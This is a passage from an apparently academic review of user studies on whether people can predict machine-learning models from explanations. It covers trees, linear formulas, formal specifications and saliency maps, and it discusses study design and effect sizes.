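Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, let participants look back at the latest five training images while they made predictions. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave one test item after every two training examples, so that participants didn't have to remember all the training examples at once. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, measured the effect of memory directly by testing 340 people with explanations either in view or recalled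 from memory. People found decision-tree rules harder to recall than to read, which made their predictions significantly less accurate. Their accuracy didn't show this drop when the explanations were weights.

Whether participants should see the explanation during the test depends on the claim being tested. A loan officer can keep the bank's rule beside her screen, so a test that hides it would understate how well she could predict decisions at work. An applicant may read a letter once and decide months later whether to take on a debt, so testing from memory is closer to that situation.

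### A group that practises without explanations

Hase and Bansal have every participant predict the model's outputs on the same items twice, first without explanations and then with them, and attribute any improvement to the explanations. Colin and colleagues object that learning effects could heavily bias the results, because by the second round participants have had more practice and have already thought about each item.

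People can get better at predicting a model through practice, without any explanations. Colin and colleagues had one group learn to predict image classifiers from examples alone, in three training sessions with a short test after each. Between the first and third tests, the group's accuracy rose from 70.1% to 78.6% on leaves and from 55.7% to 62.9% on huskies and wolves. On two kinds of fox, it was the same in both tests. The 8.5-point gain on leaves is close to the gains that Hase and Bansal found for LIME and Prototype. However, Colin and colleagues' group saw new examples in each session and Hase and Bansal's participants did not, so practice may have helped Hase and Bansal's participants less.

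Hase and Bansal's results offer a partial check on whether practice alone raised scores, because practice should have produced some improvement with every method. In the forward test, the five changes average only 0.2 points, which suggests that practice had little effect unless some of the explanations lowered scores. In the counterfactual test, all five changes are positive and average 6.1 points, so either every method helped somewhat or people did better the second time. Prototype's gain is only 3.5 points above this average, so it is weaker evidence for that method in particular.

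A comparison group that repeats the test without explanations would separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of repeating the test. In the invented study of 40 people whose accuracy rose from 63% to 69%, suppose that a second group of 40 goes from 63% to 67% without explanations. The estimated effect of the explanations is then (69 − 63) − (67 − 63) = 2 points, not 6. This estimate is less precise because it includes chance variation from both groups. If individual gains vary equally in each group, the 95% interval runs from about −5 to 9 points.

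The comparison matters even when scores fall. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas, 2023) used the four-phase forward test with 241 people at a Spanish university. Participants predicted whether a model would accept a review as being about chocolate bars or flag it as an anomaly. One group saw explanations that listed words common in normal reviews, another saw SHAP explanations, and a third saw explanations that GPT-3 generated from the review and its classification, without direct access to the model. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points in the first group and 0.5 in the second, and rose by 0.4 in the third.

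For the 78 people in the word-list group, whose changes had a standard deviation of 12.7 points, the interval is roughly −6.3 to −0.5 points. That looks like a real decline, but nobody can tell whether the explanations confused people or they were just tired by the second round. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues also balanced the items by category, not by whether the model was right. People correctly predicted 70% to 76% of the model's outputs before seeing any explanations, probably because they could judge for themselves whether a review was about chocolate.

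Colin and colleagues avoided the order problem by assigning different people to each condition. They also gave one group uninformative explanations, in case having something extra to look at made people try harder. These explanations were maps of whatever stood out visually in each image, made without reference to the model. Over the three sessions with huskies and wolves, this group scored about 5% below the group with no explanations, while the group that saw Grad-CAM heatmaps scored 34% above it. Extra effort therefore can't explain Grad-CAM's benefit in that experiment.

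For written explanations, the equivalent is a placebo, which is text that sounds like an explanation but carries no useful information. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found no significant difference in satisfaction between people who received placebos and people who received explanations they could act on, although those who received the actionable explanations maintained or improved their average scores on a puzzle. Its comparison with people who received nothing was weaker, because the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation or placebo appeared, and any difference in satisfaction could have come from that interruption.

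*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used explanations written for a different case as placebos. Readers' accuracy was indistinguishable with the real explanation, the placebo or neither, but their confidence rose whenever they had text to read. The readers were language models, so the results are not evidence about people, but the design is useful to copy. In another experiment, the comparison condition included all the numbers that the written explanation described. Otherwise, an explanation could appear to help merely by reporting the model's average error, which a one-line table could do as well.

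### Choosing participants and a task

What participants already know about a subject can help or mislead them when they predict a model's output. Rawshan and colleagues used models that judged wine quality and whether mushrooms were edible, but labeled the outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants would study the model instead of drawing on what they knew about mushrooms. Arora and colleagues used models that detect fake hotel reviews with 88% to 90% accuracy, compared with only about 60% for people.

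A task can also be too hard to show a difference. Arora and colleagues' participants predicted only 53% to 57% of outputs correctly without explanations, and no explanation clearly improved this, even when the model was linear and participants saw its weights. The participants also edited reviews to make the model less confident in its original label, and this measure did show differences between explanations. For the more complex of the two models, edits made in the test phase lowered its confidence by an average of 9.2 points among people who had trained without explanations, and by 23.6 points among those who had trained with highlighted words and a list of typical words from a simpler imitation of the model. Some people evidently learned which words mattered without learning how the model weighed them all together, which a study that asked only for predictions would have missed.

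Researchers also have to check that participants understand the task and are paying attention. Colin and colleagues used a practice session, a quiz on the instructions, and "catch" trials that repeated a training image whose answer was still on the screen, and they excluded anyone who failed a stage. Their analysis of the three main experiments included 723 of the study's 1,150 participants. This screening makes the data cleaner, but it limits the conclusion to people who can pass it, and a bank can't exclude customers who misunderstand its letters.

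Excluding people after they have been assigned to groups can also bias the comparison. If an explanation is so confusing that people give up or fail a later check, the people who remain will make it look better than it is. Baer and colleagues ran their comprehension check before assigning anyone to a group, so those exclusions could not leave one group more capable than another. In one experiment in *VisionLogic* (2025), the groups ranged from 25 to 40 people after screening and filtering. Chance can produce such differences, but readers should check how many people each group lost.

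*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that some participants in online studies use language models for their answers, and that some may hand over an entire study to a software agent. A prediction study run online could therefore be measuring how well a language model understands the explanation. Testing people in person, as Hase and Bansal did, largely avoids this problem but makes large samples expensive.

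A study needs enough participants to distinguish a negligible effect from an inconclusive result. Before collecting data, Baer and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses and analysis plan, and calculated that 50 people per group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points. They also set 10 points as the smallest meaningful difference and tested whether they could rule out a drop that large. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points when the share of the highlighting that covered the deciding feature fell from 70% to 55%, and by 6.6 points when it fell from 100% to 85%. Neither drop was statistically significant, but they could rule out a 10-point drop only in the first case. The interval for the second ran from a 14.8-point drop to a 1.7-point rise, so they called that result inconclusive.

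### A checklist for a published study

- What did participants predict? If they predicted the truth, or only rated the explanation, the study doesn't measure simulatability.
- Could they read the answer off the explanation? Look for new test items, explanations hidden during the test, or a format that can't reveal the output.
- What did the comparison group see? It should have the same examples, model outputs and background figures, with only the explanation missing.
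- Did the comparison group get as much practice? In a before-and-after study without such a group, treat the gain as the combined effect of explanation and practice.
- Was there a placebo? Without one, a gain may come from extra attention, especially if the explanation made people spend longer on each item.
- How well would someone do by ignoring the model and solving the task herself? If the paper doesn't say, compare the baseline with the model's own accuracy.
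- Did everyone answer every item? If not, look for accuracy over all items, with skipped ones counted as guesses.
- Was the explanation in view during the test, and will it be in view when people use the model?
- Who took part, and how many people did each group lose after assignment? Results from students who passed a screening test don't carry over automatically to customers.
- How many people and how many different items were there? Thousands of answers from a dozen people are still evidence from a dozen people.
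- How many comparisons did the researchers make, and which did they choose in advance? One p-value of 0.03 among twenty is weak evidence.
- If the study found no effect, how large a gain does its interval still allow? An interval that reaches 15 points can't support the claim that explanations are useless.

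## Testing people on rules, trees, linear models and formal specifications

The most direct way to test whether a readable model explains itself is to show people the model and ask them to predict its outputs. If participants can see the whole rule, tree or formula, their wrong predictions can't be due to an unfaithful explanation. Their scores can also be easier to interpret. Hase and Bansal criticized earlier simulation tests in 2020 for not isolating the effect of the explanation. But when a model uses invented variables and half its outputs are "yes", people who haven't seen it can only guess, so the baseline is 50% even without a comparison group.

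### Working through three models by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked each of 1,000 people recruited online to work out the outputs of three models. One was a decision tree, drawn as a diagram. Another was a logistic regression, a linear formula with a cut-off that turns the total into "yes" or "no". The third was a neural network with three hidden units (the intermediate calculations between input and output). For the formula and the network, participants filled in a worksheet with a blank for each multiplication and sum. The inputs had names such as "a" and "b", so nobody could rely on subject knowledge.

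After answering for one input, participants saw a slightly changed input and gave its output. Their earlier calculations for the formula and the network stayed on the screen, but there were no blanks for new calculations. Slack and colleagues analysed answers from the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

| | Right on the original input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
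|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Independent guesses | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Slack and colleagues conclude that people can interpret trees and logistic regressions, because both scores for each were clearly better than chance. Beating chance is a low standard. With a 50% baseline, NSG on the original input is 54% for the tree, 27% for the logistic regression and 20% for the network. If everyone who couldn't work out the answer guessed at random, only about a quarter of participants worked out the logistic regression's output, although they had the complete formula and step-by-step instructions.

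The worksheet was probably part of the problem. In its last step, participants had to calculate 1/(1 + 2.7⁻ᵗ), where t was their total, and answer "yes" if the result was above 0.5. That happens exactly when t is positive, so checking the sign of t instead would have made the same model much easier to use.

### Which kind of size matters

Slack and colleagues expected people to make more mistakes as the number of operations grew. They counted every comparison, arithmetic step and look-up that the program performed for one input. In their example tree, one input took 17 operations to reach an answer at a depth of 5, and another took 32 to reach one at a depth of 10. Accuracy on trees clearly fell as the number of operations rose. Accuracy on the formula and the network showed no clear trend, perhaps because each covered a narrower range of operation counts. People consistently failed on the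 largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. No tree or formula in the study needed that many operations, so the failures could be due to the number of operations or to something else about networks.

The operation count describes the path of one input through the model, so a large tree with short paths can have a low count. Piltaver and colleagues (2016) also looked beyond total size in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*. They used 69 people's answers to a 98-question survey to propose measures of a tree's readability that account for how deep its leaves are and how many branches a reader meets on the way to them.

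Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, distinguished several ways an explanation can be large. They gave participants sets of rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens to consult while answering questions. A participant might choose a meal for an alien, check a recommended meal against the rules, or say whether the verdict on that meal would change if one fact about the alien changed. The researchers recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed data from 367, excluding most of the others because they had not passed the practice questions.

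| Change to the rules | Extra time on a question answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One more line | About 1 second |
| One more term in each output | About 2 seconds |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1 to 2 seconds, which could be chance |
| One more new concept | About 6 seconds |
| Defining concepts by name instead of writing them out in each rule | 8 to 13 seconds |

As an example of the last row, the bank could write its loan rule as "approve if income is high and the applicant is secure", and define "secure" separately as having no debt or a guarantor. The main rule is then shorter, but a reader has to look up a definition. Lage and colleagues expected named concepts to save time, but found that the concepts slowed people down. They cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made simulation faster, so the slowdown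 may depend on whether readers already know the word. It may also shrink with use, since Sokol and Vogt note that repeated exposure lets people store new concepts in long-term memory.

Participants needed every concept to reach the answer but could scan past lines that didn't apply, so these figures don't quite show that concepts are harder to read than lines. The six seconds for a concept include the time spent applying it, while the one second for a line may mostly be the time it takes to skip it. That fits the results for trees, where the number of steps to an answer also mattered. The evidence on lines is also slightly inconsistent, because the paper's text reports the significant effect for the food questions while its table of results shows stronger evidence for the medical ones.

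None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed. In pilot studies, time pressure made people much less accurate, so a complicated rule might slow an unhurried loan officer by a few seconds but lead a busy one to make mistakes.

The type of question did affect accuracy. In the six experiments, the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were between 18% and 69% of the odds for a simulation question. Someone who got 90% of simulation questions right would therefore get 62% to 86% of counterfactual questions right. Counterfactual questions also took 9 to 21 seconds longer, perhaps because people first worked out the original answer and then the effect of the change. An applicant who can see the whole rule still faces the harder kind of question when she wants to know what would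 happen if she cleared her debt.

### A visible formula with two terms or eight

Slack and colleagues had no group that tried to predict a model without seeing inside it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, made this comparison in the first of four experiments, which had 3,800 participants in total. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to predict what a linear model would say about the price of apartments in New York City. Some saw a model with two features:

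price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Other participants saw a model with the same two terms and six more, for features such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. For each model, half the participants saw the formula and half saw only the predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which both models predicted the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000, so the groups differed only in how the model was presented. Everyone first saw ten apartments with the model's predictions and the actual prices.

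As the researchers had predicted before collecting data, people who saw the two-term formula were best at predicting the model. Those who saw the eight-term formula were worst, behind even people who saw no formula. We can calculate from the published test statistics that showing the two-term formula reduced people's average error by about 0.6 standard deviations compared with hiding it, and showing the eight-term formula increased it by about 0.2. The increase is small and barely distinguishable from chance. But in a repeat with 750 new people and prices closer to the US average, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 0.8 and an increase of about 0.3.

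The two-term result is good evidence that untrained readers can understand a small model when they are shown it. With a short English description and ten examples, they did much better than people who had only the examples. In a pilot for a later experiment, people who saw the two-term formula gave first estimates of new apartments' prices that were closer to the model's, even before they had seen its predictions. The researchers suspect that these participants had memorised the value of a bathroom and a square foot.

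The reason the eight-term formula made people worse is less certain. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that it overloaded them with information. They also point out that the formula lowered the price for each additional room, to allow for the overlap with the number of bedrooms, and this may have looked like a mistake. People without the formula could at least rely on the examples and their sense of what an apartment costs. Nobody tested three to seven terms, so the experiments don't show how many terms a visible formula can have before it stops helping.

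People may also find a small model with a hidden part easier to understand than a larger model they can see in full. *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021) reports a survey in which people rated a linear model with 14 features harder to understand than a model with six visible contributions and a hidden part that supplied 10% of the prediction. The survey didn't test whether people could predict either model.

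### Noticing that the model is wrong

The last two apartments in the New York experiment tested a different skill. The two-term model adds $350,000 for every bathroom and doesn't include bedrooms, so it overprices an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms. One of the apartments had one bedroom and two bathrooms and had sold for $649,000, but the model predicted $1.19 million. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it at about $1.5 million.

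After seeing the model's price, participants gave their own estimate. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who had seen a formula stayed closer to the model's excessive price than people who had not. For the two-bathroom apartment, the groups didn't differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's price. Both results appeared again when the experiment was repeated with lower prices.

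In a third experiment, participants priced each apartment themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the formula made no significant difference to how well they corrected it. The researchers guessed that in the earlier experiments, numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. They tested this on 800 new people by showing half of them a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the two-term formula again corrected the model less, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. The difference was not significant among people who got the warning. For the most extreme apartment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the estimated effect was still in the same direction, so the warning may have reduced the effect without removing it.

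These results count against Rudin's argument that judges would see what a transparent risk score leaves out. In the New York experiments, the two-term formula visibly left out bedrooms, but people who saw it were no better at correcting the resulting mistakes and were often worse. A judge might read more carefully than these members of the public, who were under no great pressure to be right, but someone would have to test judges to find out.

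Experts did use the formula to find the model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the strange apartments after seeing from the coefficients that the model would overvalue bathrooms. They write that this would have been harder with a black box. Unlike their participants, they searched for cases where the model would fail.

On the typical apartments, people who saw the two-term formula also followed the model no more closely than people with the hidden eight-term model, although both groups would have been more accurate if they had followed it exactly. In a related experiment, *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features in an explanation affected people's ability to tell which of two models was more accurate. A short formula seems to help people predict a model's output much more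 than it helps them judge how accurate the model is.

### Tables, trees and the first question

The same model can appear in several formats, as the bank's rule has. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared tables, trees in which every question has two answers, ordinary rules and "oblique" rules. Ordinary rules test one feature at a time, while oblique rules combine several in one condition, such as "income minus twice the debt is above 20,000". The researchers gave inexperienced users problems to solve with each format and recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence. Lage and colleagues report that people in the study's credit-scoring task were more accurate with tables and preferred them.

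A table suits this kind of question because the reader only has to find the right entry. But tables grow quickly as conditions are added. The loan rule needs at most eight rows, while a rule with ten yes-or-no conditions could need 1,024. Preferences also differ between tasks. Lage and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which people playing games preferred trees to tables. They also cite a 2016 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues, in which people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from independent rules than from an ordered list, where readers have to keep track of which earlier rules have failed.

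*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) reports an experiment in which people read rules much faster when each feature was always in the same column. Drawing the conditions as small graphics also helped somewhat. Neither change made people less accurate.

Trees can mislead people about which feature matters most, and a test of prediction can miss this. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, asked people to name the feature that mattered most to a model overall. Those who saw a tree often chose the feature in its first question, the root, whether or not that was correct, even though the instructions had covered feature importance.

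In the version of the loan tree that checks for a guarantor first and income last, for example, changing an applicant's income reverses the decision for six of the eight kinds of applicant, while adding or removing a guarantor reverses it for only two. Someone could use this tree to predict every decision correctly and still wrongly tell a rejected applicant that having a guarantor matters most.

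People did worse on this question with trees than with any other model, but the wording may have lowered the scores. Bell and colleagues showed participants one pupil or house and then asked about the model as a whole, and some answered about that case instead.

### Readable models against black boxes

Bell and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether people understand readable models better than black boxes. They ran one study with 168 people who worked in schools and another with 168 who worked in property rental and leasing. The school models predicted whether a pupil would fail, and the housing models predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one readable model (a tree or a linear formula) and one black box (a random forest, with or without SHAP scores), and predicted one output of each.

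On average, people predicted the readable models no better than the black boxes. People given the black box without SHAP scores did best in the school study, while those given the black box with SHAP scores did best in the housing study. Participants also found the readable models more confusing.

This result does not necessarily contradict the apartment experiments, because the comparison was different. In Bell and colleagues' studies, all participants, including those with the black box, received a list of the model's most important features. Participants with a readable model also received the tree or formula. The result therefore suggests that a diagram or formula adds little for people who already have such a list, not that people can predict a model they know nothing about.

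The participants also knew the subject. The school models were correct about 82% to 87% of the time, so a teacher who ignored the model and judged the pupil herself could often have matched its output. This would tend to hide any difference between the presentations. Slack and colleagues' participants had no such knowledge, and they did much better with trees than with the other models. With 160 answers in each group, Bell and colleagues could easily have missed a true difference of 10 percentage points. Bell and colleagues' studies are good evidence against a large general advantage for readable models among people who know the field, but not against a modest one.

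### Checking a formal specification

Engineers use formal specifications to state exactly what a robot or other system may do. One language for this is signal temporal logic (STL), in which formulas describe how quantities change over time. For example,

G₍₀,₂₀₎(distance from guard > 1) ∧ F₍₀,₂₀₎(at flag)

means that for the first 20 seconds the robot must *always* (G) stay more than one metre from the guard, and that at *some* moment (F) in that time it must be at the flag. The specification is exact, and researchers often describe such formulas as interpretable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed formulas in temporal logic were interpretable by people. None had tested this on anyone other than the authors.

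The experiment had 62 participants, some of them volunteers from the general public and others from research groups in formal methods, the field that develops formal specification languages. Participants saw the starting positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether *every* plan that met the specification would win the game for blue. If not, they had to say whether no plan could meet the specification or some plans that met it would let blue lose. After practice questions with feedback, each participant answered 30 test cases and was paid for every correct answer.

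On average, participants got 45% of the answers right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants answered "valid" more often than not, both for valid specifications and for those that let blue lose. Suppose a specification tells the robot to reach the flag and bring it home, but doesn't mention the guard. A participant can easily imagine a plan that meets the specification and wins, but to answer correctly they must also think of one that meets it and runs into the guard. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped once they had found one winning plan.

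This task is harder than forward simulation because it asks about all possible behaviours at once, and people do better when they only have to check one. Siu and colleagues reanalysed a study by Greenman and others, in which students and researchers decided whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula in a related logic. They scored higher, although they chose between two answers instead of three and all had some training. Here too, people had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match. The STL results therefore show that people are poor at checking whether a specification is safe, the task for which engineers say they want readable specifications. They don't show that people can't predict what a specification allows in a given case.

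The format of the specifications had no significant effect on accuracy. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English but weren't significantly more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the whole problem. Size had no significant effect either, though the specifications ranged only from 17 to 49 symbols and participants tended to make slightly more errors on the longer ones.

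People more familiar with formal methods tended to get more answers right, but the correlation was only 0.28, and scores varied widely among the 13 who said they knew the field well. Those 13 were very confident, and about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. An engineer therefore can't safely use such a person's confidence to decide which specifications need a second check.

Formal training may not include much practice at checking specifications by hand. Siu and colleagues point out that experts seldom do this, and suggest that experience in auditing, where people look for ways to break rules, might be more useful. They cite earlier work by Vinter and colleagues on computer scientists who read Z, another specification language. In that work, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training, and short courses helped people read specifications but not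 interpret them correctly. The experts also reasoned less logically when a specification mentioned familiar things, because they relied on what they knew about those things.

Even after these results, *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) introduces STL as "intuitive". It also says that translating requirements into formulas takes significant skill, and that language models make errors when they do the translation, so people have to supervise them carefully. A supervisor has to notice when a formula permits something it shouldn't, which Siu and colleagues' participants usually failed to do.

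### When a small model is enough

The two experiments on the two-term price formula give the strongest support for the view that a small transparent model needs no separate explanation. Untrained people predicted the formula's output much better when they could see the formula, and this held with different participants and prices. Slack and colleagues' trees give weaker support, because nearly a quarter of the answers were wrong even with the whole tree in view. Lage and colleagues' participants could use rule sets of up to ten lines without a clear loss of accuracy, but most recruits were not included in the analysis, so the result is about people who had already shown in practice questions that they could use such rules.

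A model's size therefore matters mainly because it affects how many steps a reader must take to get from an input to its answer. A format that removes steps or makes the right entry easier to find can help as much as a smaller model, but translating symbols into English doesn't help much when the reasoning is the hard part. The evidence on training is thinner, because none of these experiments trained some readers but not others and then gave both groups the same model. The main result on expertise, from the STL study, is a correlation, and people who study formal methods may have been better at logic to begin with.

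A bank that publishes its three-condition rule in plain English can reasonably expect most loan officers to predict individual decisions from it, especially if they pass a few practice questions first. It shouldn't expect them to notice that the rule is missing a condition it should have, or to confirm that the rule never approves a certain kind of applicant. A program can check exactly whether the rule ever approves such applicants, as the solvers for sufficient reasons already do. The apartment experiments suggest two easy ways to help officers notice a missing condition: flag unusual applicants, and have officers write down their own decision before they see the model's.

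## Testing people on feature scores, prototypes and concepts

A reader who has the bank's whole rule can work out any decision, however slowly. A heat map, a set of prototypes or a concept score gives only part of the model's calculation or an approximation of it, so the reader has to guess the rest.

### What each output leaves to the reader

A heat map, or saliency map, is a feature attribution for a picture, with the scores shown as colours. The simplest method, Occlusion, covers one patch at a time and records how far the model's score for a label such as "horse" falls. Other methods use gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages these over several noisy copies of the picture. Grad-CAM calculates them at a late layer of the network, which gives broad regions instead of scattered dots. If the map highlights a horse's legs,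 the reader has to infer what about the legs mattered and whether the model would still recognise a horse lying down.

A prototype is a patch of a training image that stands for a class. ProtoPNet, a neural network designed to be interpretable, compares regions of a new photograph with prototypes such as the wing of a particular species of bird. It scores each match for similarity, multiplies the scores by weights and predicts the class with the highest total. The explanation takes the form "this looks like that", so to predict the model's output, a reader has to judge similarity the way the network scores it.

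Concept scores come from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). Researchers collect pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and find the direction in the network's internal values that separates them from other pictures. The score is the share of pictures in a class, such as zebras, for which a small step in that direction makes the model favour the class more. A high score means that stripes generally push the model toward "zebra", but it doesn't measure how much they matter relative to everything else in a given picture. A concept bottleneck model builds concepts into its structure by first predicting a list of concepts and then calculating its output from those alone, much as Barbiero and his co-authors recommend.

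### Feedback helped where explanations did not

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, studied a model that answers written questions about pictures. They recruited 280 people on Mechanical Turk and gave each person one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 pictures. Some participants predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Others picked its exact answer from the 1,000 it could give. The first 50 pictures were for practice and the other 50 were the test.

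During practice, some participants learned after each prediction what the model had done. Some also saw an explanation: a Grad-CAM map, a map of the image regions and words the model attended to, or a bar chart of its confidence in its top five answers, with the answers hidden.

| | No feedback | Feedback | A simple strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the model be right? | 62.7% | 75.8% | 58.3% (always say yes) |
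| What exactly will it answer? | 21.3% | 51.1% | 31.4% (always give its commonest answer to that question) |

Feedback removed 35% of the errors in the first task and 38% in the second, if we apply the NSG formula to feedback instead of explanations. Explanations made no statistically significant difference, with or without feedback. Participants who got feedback could learn the model's tendencies, such as answering "no" to "Is it raining?" almost regardless of the picture, which a map of where the model looked doesn't reveal.

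The study could have missed a modest benefit because its 280 participants were spread over at least 14 combinations of task and condition, an average of at most 20 people each. The maps did contain some usable information. A small neural network predicted the model's failures with 73% accuracy when it received the question and the Grad-CAM map, compared with 65% when it received general image features instead of the map, though it had far more than 50 examples to learn from. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

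*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) reports that, with another system, explanations did help people anticipate failure on the questions the system got wrong.

### Heat maps of cats, wolves and foxes

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) showed 14 photographs to 64 people with technical backgrounds. Participants predicted whether a network would detect a cat in seven of the photographs and a horse in the other seven. With each photograph, everyone saw 12 similar ones and the network's results for them. Half of the participants also saw heat maps for these 12 examples. The test photograph never had a heat map, so a map could not reveal the network's result.

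People who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't see them (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs, and gives an NSG of about 12%. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval for the difference from just above zero to about 11 percentage points.

Even the better score was below the 71% that participants would have got by always answering "yes". That answer was right for 10 of the 14 photographs, because the network detected the animal six times correctly and four times when there was no such animal. Participants could have inferred this strategy from the examples, since the network had detected the animal in 9 of every 12. Instead, they tended to assume that the network would be right. They predicted 79% of its correct detections, but only 47% of its false ones and 37% of its misses.

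Alqaraawi and colleagues also give figures of 49% for false detections and 44% for misses, apparently for the people who saw maps. If so, nearly all of the benefit came from photographs that the network got wrong. Among people who saw maps, 84% of the features they thought the network used were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% among people without maps. The researchers worry that maps may distract people from lighting and contrast, which can affect the output but don't belong to any one part of the image.

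How much the maps help depends heavily on the model. Colin and colleagues ran the same experiment on three classifiers. The table gives participants' average accuracy over the three test sessions without maps, and the change in percentage points with each kind of map. An asterisk marks results significantly better than those with no map.

| | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Two kinds of fox |
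|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM | +20.9* | +7.4 | −6.3 |
| Occlusion | +13.3* | +7.4 | −4.5 |
| SmoothGrad | +12.4* | +9.8* | −4.4 |
| Plain gradients | +4.0 | +9.6* | +0.1 |

Grad-CAM raised scores on huskies and wolves, with an NSG of 54%, one of the largest effects in this literature. It lowered scores on foxes, though not significantly. Plain gradients helped little on huskies and wolves but were among the best methods on leaves.

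The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, so a map that highlights the snow instead of the animal nearly reveals the rule. A map that highlights a fox's ears reveals little, because both kinds of fox have ears and the map doesn't show whether the network is responding to pointed ears or broad ones. Colin and colleagues describe this as knowing "where" to look but not "what" to look for. They also measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and maps helped less when the regions were more alike. This fits their account, but with only three pairs of classes, something else about the foxes could be responsible.

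Mixed results like these are normal. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found it "quite common" for the maps to have no effect on people's performance or even make it worse. When people had to judge the AI, for example by predicting its output, the maps usually helped only when the AI was wrong, as seems to have happened with the cats and horses. The method used to produce the maps made surprisingly little difference.

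### Readers who know machine learning

Members of the public may not know how to read these maps. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested 42 people with some machine-learning experience on two tasks that a developer might do. In the model selection task, participants compared a model that detected buses and trains with one that researchers had deliberately trained on cars, vans and trucks instead, and chose the one more likely to be right about each picture. In the counterfactual simulation task, they saw the first model's output for a picture and predicted whether blurring part of the picture would change that output.

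The researchers used SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and an "oracle" map they invented. The oracle map followed simple rules and came close to giving away the answer, so it should show the most any heat map could achieve. Some groups saw maps only while they studied 32 examples, and others also saw them during the test.

| | Model selection | Effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
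| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No group differed significantly from the group without maps after correction for multiple comparisons. With about six people in each of the seven groups, this is weak evidence about whether maps help. On the blurring task, the published intervals are consistent with the oracle lowering scores by about 5 points or raising them by about 27. That range is too narrow, because the intervals match a calculation that treats each of a group's 72 answers as independent.

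Participants' written answers are more informative. On the blurring task, the simplest pattern was that blurring didn't change the output when the model had found no bus or train. Five of the six people without maps mentioned this, but only 3 of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps did. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 500 times, although this was only one of several things the researchers counted. One person who had seen Grad-CAM maps thought the model had trouble with vehicles at an angle of more than 45 degrees. The maps seem to have led some people to look for details and miss a pattern that a plain list of results would have shown them.

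The oracle was more encouraging for model selection. Of the 12 people who saw it, 5 mentioned how the models differed on cars, compared with 1 of the 6 who saw no maps. But the people who saw the oracle were not clearly better at choosing between the models.

### Prototypes and belief in wrong predictions

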